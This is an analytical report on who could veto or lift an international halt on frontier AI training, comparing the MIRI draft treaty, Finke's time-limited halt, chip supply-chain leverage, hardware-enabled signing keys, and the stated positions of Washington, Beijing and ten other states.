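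The same vetoes make the halt hard to tighten. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can lower the limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so one member can restore the old limit by withholding approval. For ordinary changes, the text is unclear on whether the Council must approve them or whether they stand unless a member vetoes them. A government could block a change by doing nothing under the first reading, but would have to object under the second.

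AI could keep improving even if the limit on training computation stayed the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. The draft also restricts research into better methods, which should slow this trend, but Scher and colleagues still expect some progress. Either power could therefore let the halt weaken by refusing to lower the limit, without voting to lift the halt.

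Negative consensus, which the WTO uses to adopt dispute rulings, would reverse this. An emergency reduction would then stand unless both Council members agreed to cancel it. That would suit the draft's aim of erring on the side of caution, but it would also let one power and a sympathetic Director-General impose stricter limits on the other. Washington and Beijing would be less likely to sign a treaty with that rule.

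The Director-General's appointment is another weak point. The Council must appoint one every four years, but Article III has no procedure for a deadlock. A power that wanted to prevent emergency reductions could refuse to agree on a successor, much as the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body.

The Council also controls inspections of suspected sites. Scher and colleagues base these on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote against it. Their draft instead requires both the United States and China to approve an inspection, so either can block one at its own sites. Their main safeguard is that both powers would also run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns. Other parties have no right to that information, so they would find it harder to tell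 whether one of the two had secretly resumed training.

### Amendment, duration and withdrawal

An amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree on it. They must send the proposal to all parties with an explanation. Other parties may suggest amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them. All parties may attend a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot change the treaty. The commentary says revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but Article XIV requires the support of only two.

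The MIRI draft would let the United States and China change every party's obligations without any other party's acceptance. This gives a small state less protection than it has at the WTO, where most amendments that create new duties bind only the members that accept them.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt. Researchers should have years of success in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls against misuse, and an internationally monitored project should carry out further development. These conditions appear in the commentary, but the amendment article does not require the Council to follow them. The two powers could therefore lift the halt before scientists were satisfied, or one of them could keep it in force long afterwards.

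The treaty has no end date, and a state cannot legally resume training by leaving it. A party may leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must first give up its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment, or make them unusable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could still use sanctions against it and, as a last resort, force.

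The draft is less clear about what happens to the Council if one of its two members leaves. On a literal reading, the remaining member could amend the treaty alone, unless the Council had already admitted another member.

### A halt with an end date

Finke's workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) concentrates on how a halt should end. He assumes that China and NATO's members have signed a limit on training computation like MIRI's, while some other states have not. He also assumes that signatories could not physically stop one another's training, so the main harm to a country that broke the agreement would be to its reputation.

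Finke's halt would last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the signatories accepted the conditions, the limit would rise as developers and governments met them. If they had not agreed on conditions by the end of the fifth year, the halt would end unless they agreed to extend it by two years.

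Finke borrows the idea of settling details later from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they agreed on limits. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, he would impose the limits first and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. Signatories would also have some experience of the halt by the time they had to choose those conditions. He leaves the final decision to governments because he expects them to disagree about the risk, and an organisation acting alone might choose conditions that some found too strict or too lax.

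The end date in Finke's design reverses the effect of a veto. If the United States wants to resume training and China does not, China can keep the MIRI halt in place by refusing to lift it. Under Finke's design, the United States can reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the halt to expire at the end of the fifth year. China then has to offer something in return for an extension or accept weaker conditions than it wants.

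An extension would be hard to get if every signatory had to agree. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 signatories. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing, all 33 would agree only about 18 per cent of the time, though coordination within NATO might improve the odds.

A small signatory such as Montenegro would have the same formal veto over an extension as the United States, but only the American veto would be effective. If only Montenegro refused, the other 32 signatories could sign a new agreement without it and lose very little. If the United States refused, a new agreement would leave out the country with the most advanced AI.

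Finke recognises that a fixed end date has drawbacks. Developers who expected the halt to lapse could prepare to expand, and companies would know when to lobby governments. He accepts these drawbacks partly because governments have used time limits before and can easily verify that the date has passed. New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February, had such a limit, and the two governments extended it once, by five years.

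A signatory could also leave before the fifth year by giving four months' notice and citing extraordinary events. Finke bases that period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, so that signatories could react if an outside state began building one. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up. Under the clause, either great power could probably leave legally whenever it wished, because governments usually judge for themselves whether events are extraordinary. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similarly worded clause.

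### Letting a chosen group decide

If all signatories are unlikely to agree, Finke suggests naming a smaller group of them whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. He does not say which states the group should include or how they should vote. If it consisted of the United States and China, it would resemble MIRI's Council, except that the halt would end if the two failed to agree.

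How many states should hold a veto depends on what happens if they can't agree. The treaty in the MIRI draft has no end date, so the halt continues by default and each additional veto makes it harder to lift. In Finke's design the treaty expires, and each additional veto makes it harder to agree on conditions for ending the halt, which makes it more likely to end without them. Supporters of a long halt should therefore want a large Council under the MIRI draft but a small deciding group under Finke's design.

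The choice of members would also affect the conditions for resuming training. A group limited to states with advanced AI industries would know the most about the technology and have the most to gain from resuming. The test-ban treaty's Annex 2 similarly gave no say to countries that would suffer from fallout but had no reactors. A group that included some states without AI industries might set stricter conditions. But if the group had to act by consensus, one member that wanted training to resume could refuse all conditions and wait for the halt to expire.

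### Two powers want to resume and a small state objects

Suppose the United States and China both want to resume training, but Iceland, a NATO member, considers it too dangerous. The table compares Iceland's legal position under the two designs and under a third, hypothetical treaty, which imposes a halt with no end date that only a consensus of all parties can lift.

| Rule | How the two powers could resume legally | Effect of Iceland's objection |
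|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Amend the treaty or approve a higher limit | None |
| Finke, all signatories decide | Refuse an extension and wait, or withdraw on four months' notice | It can block the conditions for relaxing the halt, but not its expiry |
| Finke, a subset decides | The same, or agree on lenient conditions with the rest of the subset | None if Iceland is outside the subset; if inside, it may block conditions but not expiry |
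| Consensus of all parties | Persuade Iceland, or withdraw if the treaty allows it | The halt continues for every state that remains a party |

Only the hypothetical rule would let Iceland legally keep the halt in place. Even then, the treaty would need a definition of consensus like the WTO's. Without one, a chair might declare the halt lifted over Iceland's objection, as the chair in Cancún overrode Bolivia's. A requirement that every party ratify the decision would protect Iceland better.

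The strength of Iceland's veto would depend largely on the treaty's withdrawal rule. Under Finke's withdrawal clause, the two powers could resume training after four months. Under MIRI's, they would have to give up their chips before leaving, so on paper Iceland could hold them to the halt indefinitely.

An AI training halt could require all parties to agree before lifting it, even if no clause says so. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, the parties can end a treaty at any time if all of them consent. If the treaty has no clause on ending it or leaving it, a party normally has no right to withdraw alone, unless the parties intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. A halt without such clauses could therefore give Iceland a strong legal veto, which is one reason the United States and China would be unlikely to sign it.

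### What other proposals provide

Finke observes that earlier proposals focused on restrictions and paid little attention to how governments would relax them. Some leave the decision to tests or technical bodies. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose that AI companies stop together when a model shows dangerous capabilities and resume once they meet safety thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), propose letting a network of national AI safety institutes pause development they judged too risky. Both schemes are narrower than a general halt, and governments would still have to decide who sets the safety standards.

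In October 2026 a group of researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which they summarise in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Manufacturers would make only chips that can run approved models but are impractical for training new ones. The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more. It would be slow to reverse under any voting rule, because manufacturers would first have to start making training chips again.

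### The case for open great-power control

One advantage of the MIRI draft is that it puts in writing the kind of inequality that Steinberg found hidden behind equal rights at the WTO. A government that reads Article III of the draft knows before it joins that it will have no vote, so it can ask for something else in return, such as security guarantees or access to permitted AI services, instead of relying on a veto that it might not be able to use.

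Limiting the veto to two states also means fewer governments can demand payment for their consent. If lifting the halt were worth trillions of dollars, a small state with a veto could ask for a large payment, and companies or foreign governments would have a strong reason to bribe or threaten its leaders. Because the United States and China are rivals, each has a reason to block a change that would mainly help the other. While they disagree, their vetoes may protect other countries from a hasty restart better than many vetoes held by weaker states would.

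States could be pressured to join the draft treaty even though it is open to them. Article I denies states outside the treaty any AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues would accept sanctions against reluctant states if incentives failed. As in the Uruguay Round, a government might accept terms it disliked because staying out had become worse. Its signature would then be weak evidence that it thought the terms fair.

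Scher and colleagues also choose a more exclusive structure than the precedents they cite. They say the Council follows the "NPT's Board of Governors", presumably meaning the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has 35 members from all regions and can decide by vote. The importance of the United States and China to AI is a good argument for requiring their consent, but it does not explain why no other country's consent should be required.

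### States that bear the risk without building AI

The strongest argument for wider participation is that an AI disaster would spread beyond the countries that caused it. Finke and the MIRI team both think the most serious risks threaten all of humanity, and about four fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China.

The two powers might resume training too early for everyone else because they would gain more from it. Suppose that resuming would bring each power a gain of 10 and every other state a gain of 2, while a catastrophe would cost each state 100. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, each state's expected loss is 5. Each power therefore expects a net gain of 5, and every other state a net loss of 3. The powers would accept any risk below 10 per cent, but the other states only a risk below 2 per cent. The powers' rivalry would not protect the other states,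 because both powers would gain by resuming.

The gap would close if other states received a larger share of the benefits. With a gain of 10 each, they would accept the same risk as the powers. Some poorer countries might even want to resume sooner, for example if they expected better medicines from more capable AI. A two-member Council could ignore them too, since one member's veto would keep the halt in force.

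In September 2026, 22 political leaders, including those of Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Canada, called for international oversight of the most advanced AI models. They asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, support verification and bring governments together when systems crossed defined capability thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. At the Barbados summit, Guterres called it "an extremely dangerous development" that two countries and a few companies held most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons, dpa-AFX reports. Both appeals support broader participation, but neither asks for each state to have a veto over lifting a halt.

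A treaty could instead give other states a collective say, for instance by requiring the consent of the United States, China and two thirds of the remaining parties to lift the halt. Iceland could then block a restart only as part of a group of more than a third of those parties. The two powers could still try to win over individual governments with aid or access to AI, as large states did with coalition members at the WTO. They would also have to accept that other countries could stop them from resuming training even when they agreed with each other, which neither the MIRI draft nor Finke's design requires.

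## Which states could in fact stop or restart frontier AI training

A treaty could give Iceland a veto over lifting a halt on frontier training, but Iceland could not physically stop a training run in Texas. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, so a state that controls the chips, or the factories that make them, may have more power to stop or restart training than one with only a vote.

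### Where the chips and developers are

The United States has received 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022, and China about 10 per cent, including the chips it makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so. These estimates come from customs records and appear in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports by the American research institute Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, some of it in data centres abroad.

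Frontier developers are even more concentrated. By August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models in Epoch's database, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg. Broader counts can make the field look more open than it is. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), for example, includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and training at that scale can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars.

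China's share is the least certain of these figures. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because little information is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of an implied national total of about 2 million, but the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

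The distribution of computing capacity may not change much in the next few years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15 per cent of world capacity, Europe 5 per cent, and all other countries except the United States 11 per cent. That would leave the United States with about 69 per cent.

### What suppliers could withhold

No country makes frontier AI chips alone. American companies design most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, mostly from South Korea, to supply data as fast as they can process it. Japan supplies light-sensitive chemicals and several kinds of factory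 equipment.

| Step | Main supplier | Alternatives | Likely effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Huawei in China | Buyers lose new designs, but keep the chips they have |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | TSMC in Arizona, Samsung, Intel, Chinese factories | Most deliveries of new leading chips stop within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Micron, an American company | Chip production falls when stocks run out |
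| EUV lithography | Netherlands | None | Factories cannot expand, and existing machines eventually need parts |
| Materials and equipment | Japan | Partial, in several countries | Production falls when stocks run out |

The further a supplier is from the finished chip, the longer its refusal to sell usually takes to have an effect. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could continue making chips with those it already owned. A Dutch ban on spare parts and servicing would affect production sooner.

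These suppliers also depend on the United States. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in California, and American export rules cover many foreign products made with American technology. After American lobbying, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019. The Netherlands can therefore withhold a vital machine from a great power, but this case doesn't show that it could do so if the United States objected.

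In July 2019, Japan tried to use its position as a supplier against South Korea by tightening controls on exports of three chip-making materials during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean chipmakers avoided a major stoppage. They found other suppliers and used their stocks, and Japan continued to approve some shipments. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But Huawei will probably produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and without foreign memory that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. South Korea could therefore do much more to slow China's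 expansion than to stop training in the United States.

### Chips already installed

If a supplier refuses new deliveries, the chips already installed keep running. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the total stock grows at the same rate, from 100 units today to 250 after one year and 625 after two. If all deliveries stopped now, developers would still have about 100 units, apart from breakdowns. That would be 40 per cent of the expected stock after one year and 16 per cent after two.

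Existing chips could do a great deal of training that the MIRI draft would forbid. Sixteen H100 chips can perform about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a week. At that rate, 100,000 of them could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times the draft's upper limit, in about 16 weeks. That run would use 0.6 per cent of the world's capacity, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 per cent of China's estimated 2 million.

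Epoch AI found in 2026 that most of the world's AI computing capacity probably does not go to frontier laboratories, though their share is growing. A government could therefore redirect some chips from other work to frontier training, if they were in data centres with fast enough connections.

Better training methods would weaken a supply ban further. At the rate of improvement the MIRI team cites, in two years the same chips could train a model that would take nine times as much computation to train today. A supplier's objection might therefore take years to become a serious obstacle, and even then developers could keep making progress.

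A government with large data centres on its territory can stop training there much faster than a supplier can, because it can order the operators to stop at once and cut off their electricity if they refuse.

### How hardware keys would work

Engineers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) as a way to give other states direct control over AI chips wherever they are. Each chip would have a security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, and the processor would check whether the chip's work complied with agreed rules, such as a limit on training.

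In *Part III* of a series of reports on the proposal, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain how governments could control the rules. The manufacturer would store the public keys of selected governments, the "approvers", in the security processor. Each government could sign a new set of rules with its matching private key. The processor would accept the rules only if it verified signatures from at least *k* of the *n* key-holders. This differs from a climate conference, where the chair can ignore an objection and declare a decision adopted.

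Suppose the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea hold one key each, and the current rules forbid large training runs. The table compares requiring five signatures with requiring three. The probabilities assume that each government decides independently.

| | Five of five must sign | Three of five must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals needed to block new rules | 1 | 3 |
| Combinations of signers that can approve them | 1 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
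| Chance of approval if each is 90 per cent likely to sign | 59 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Chance of approval if each is 50 per cent likely to sign | 3 per cent | 50 per cent |

With a threshold of five, the Netherlands could keep the halt in force on every chip that had the mechanism. With a threshold of three, the United States, Japan and South Korea could lift it even if the Netherlands and China objected. The same threshold would also let China, Japan and the Netherlands sign new limits that applied to American chips.

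If new rules need *k* of *n* votes to pass, blocking them takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. Governments could also have different numbers of votes. If the United States and China had two votes each, the other three governments had one each, and new rules needed six of the seven votes, either great power could block them alone, while each of the others would need one ally.

Aarne and Petrie would also have each set of rules expire, perhaps three months after adoption, so that nobody could keep using old rules indefinitely. If no new rules arrived in time, the chip would lock down or fall back on a more restrictive basic set. One government with a veto could then shut down every chip by refusing to sign. To prevent this, they suggest letting a majority extend the current rules. In the example with five equal votes, the Netherlands could still block a change, but it would need two allies to make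 the current rules expire.

### Should every key-holder have a veto?

Aarne and Petrie mainly analyse a small group of powerful approvers, each with a veto. They argue that the vetoes would prevent a coalition from abusing the rules, for example by slowing a type of chip used mostly in one country or by forcing a leading state to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. They also consider the argument that every major stakeholder should have to consent to AI development that affects all of humanity. A veto would be less disruptive if the chips used for research were separate from those running everyday AI services.

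Their main objection to giving every approver a veto is that new restrictions would require the consent of the government least worried about the risk. Adding approvers would make a refusal more likely. It would also slow negotiations, a serious drawback in a fast-moving field. An approver could demand concessions for its signature. If it had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips, it could gain an advantage by keeping everyone else's in place. A supermajority rule would let other states restrain a government that was becoming too powerful.

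The first objection applies when chips start with permissive rules and governments want to tighten them. If the chips start with a halt on training, a veto lets the most cautious approver keep the halt in force.

FlexHEGs were still a proposal when Aarne and Petrie wrote. Commercial chips already have some security features, but Aarne and Petrie doubt these are secure enough for rival governments to trust. States would need to agree on a design, build tamper-resistant enclosures and inspect the factories. A chip may also be unable to detect whether a computation is dangerous from the computation alone. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, would begin by giving inspectors physical access to chips and would develop on-chip controls later.

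Hardware keys would not by themselves control the millions of chips already installed without them. A government could also leave the system gradually by making new chips without the keys. Aarne and Petrie note that no single state has a complete supply chain for frontier chips, so the other suppliers would have some time to respond.

### What Washington and Beijing want

Neither government supports a general slowdown. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed "globalist regulation" of AI and said "we won't allow that to happen", according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" but in need of careful management. The next day his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American laboratories must keep their technological lead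 as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

There is some opposition to this in Congress. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, calling on lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". She was speaking for herself, and her appeal did not change the administration's position.

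China says more about international rules but also wants development to continue. In September a foreign ministry spokesman responded to American executives' calls for a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day he said that China gives equal weight to development and security and supports the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). On 23 October China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, proposed that China and the United States discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

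Senior Chinese researchers again argued against a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong, according to the Free Press Journal's early December report *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. If Xue is right, Gao's restrictions could come too late.

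The dialogue the two governments announced in September is more modest. Both described its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

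When the presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent afterwards described an understanding on military AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting contained it. Free Press Journal reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI risks at the summit, and that the status of the dialogue is unclear. The presidents may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

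*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders left major disagreements on chips and export controls unresolved. Since no halt exists, either the United States or China can prevent one by continuing to train frontier AI.

### Ten states compared

The table covers a halt without hardware keys, where other governments want to resume frontier training and the state in the first column objects. To veto this effectively, the state must control something the others need, withstand pressure, and avoid being bypassed. The ratings are this report's own judgements, based on the evidence above and each state's political ties, not findings from a published study.

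| State | What it could refuse | Could it withstand pressure? | Could others bypass it? | Effective veto over a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Use of most of the world's AI chips | Yes | Partly, because China could train alone | Strong |
| China | Use of its own chips, exports of some minerals | Yes | Yes, the United States could train alone | Partial |
| Taiwan | Almost all new leading AI chips | Probably not for long | Yes at first, with installed chips | Weak |
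| Netherlands | EUV machines, parts and servicing | Perhaps, with EU support | Yes for some years, with existing machines | Weak |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Doubtful | Yes at first, and partly through Micron | Weak |
| Japan | Materials and factory equipment | For a time | Partly, with stocks and other suppliers | Weak |
| United Kingdom | Research and data centres on its territory | For a time | Yes, companies could move the work | None |
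| India | Data centres and access to its market | Probably | Yes | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Use of its data centres | Doubtful | Yes, with data centres elsewhere | None |
| Samoa | Only its consent | Doubtful | Yes | None |

The United States comes closest to an effective veto because it can shut down most of the relevant chips and restrict supplies to others, but it could not stop all training. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States wanted to resume training and every other country objected, it could restart on its own.

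China could also restart alone, with fewer chips. Its power to stop an American restart is mainly political, since it can threaten to resume training too. That threat would deter Washington if it preferred a joint halt to a race, but not if it was confident of winning the race. China could also retaliate in other areas, as Russia did in the climate talks. China has retaliated over technology before, restricting exports of rare-earth minerals during its 2025 trade dispute with the United States.

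Taiwan has the most important chip factories but little freedom to close them to the United States or China. It relies on American weapons to defend itself against China, which claims the island. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa over the status of its office there, then suspended them within days. China would probably also oppose giving Taiwan a separate vote or key, because it does not recognise Taiwan as a state.

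The Netherlands faces pressure from both sides. In autumn 2025 its government issued an order taking control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which threatened European car production, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November. The government had issued the order to protect supplies of ordinary chips, so the case offers little evidence about EUV machines, but it shows how quickly retaliation can reach other industries.

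South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection. Japan has the larger economy and a broader range of suppliers, while South Korea's memory chips are harder to replace quickly. Both could delay an expansion of training, but neither could switch off an American data centre.

The United Kingdom could stop work at Google DeepMind's London offices, but Google could move much of it to the United States. India showed that it can sustain a lone objection when it blocked an agreement that needed its consent to be added to the WTO treaty. American and Chinese developers, however, could train without Indian chips or data centres.

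A Gulf state can turn off the electricity to the data centres it hosts, but it needs American permission to import the best chips. The Emirati company G42 began phasing out Chinese equipment in 2023 to protect its access to American technology. In November 2026 the United States moved to limit the remote access to advanced chips that several countries can give Chinese companies, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). A host government may therefore not be free to decide who uses the chips on its territory.

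### What weaker states could do together

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could together stop most production of new leading AI chips. They would be harder to replace or punish as a group than separately. But some of their largest companies would lose sales, and each country would be tempted to make a private deal with Washington. Japan and South Korea joined the United States, the United Kingdom, India, the United Arab Emirates and four other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains on 15 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. This makes the four chip-producing countries less likely to act together against the United States.

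States without chip industries have less to withhold. Even if every country except the United States and China closed its AI data centres, more than 80 per cent of the capacity added since 2022 would remain. But these states could undermine a halt by hosting developers who wanted to avoid it. Scher and colleagues think that without worldwide enforcement, a halt by the United States and China would probably last only a couple of years before another developer caught up. The smaller states' cooperation is therefore valuable to the two powers, and they could ask for a say in any decision to resume training as a condition of joining.

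With hardware keys, small states could turn that say into control over the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them could act as one approver. If the bloc replaced the Netherlands in the example with seven votes, it would need only Japan or South Korea as an ally to block a restart. With a full veto, it could block a restart alone.

The bloc would then need its own rule for deciding when to sign. If it had 61 members and used majority voting, the United States and China would need to win over 31 governments to get its signature. If it acted by consensus, any member could block the signature, but a great power that wanted to keep the halt would need to persuade only one member to block it.
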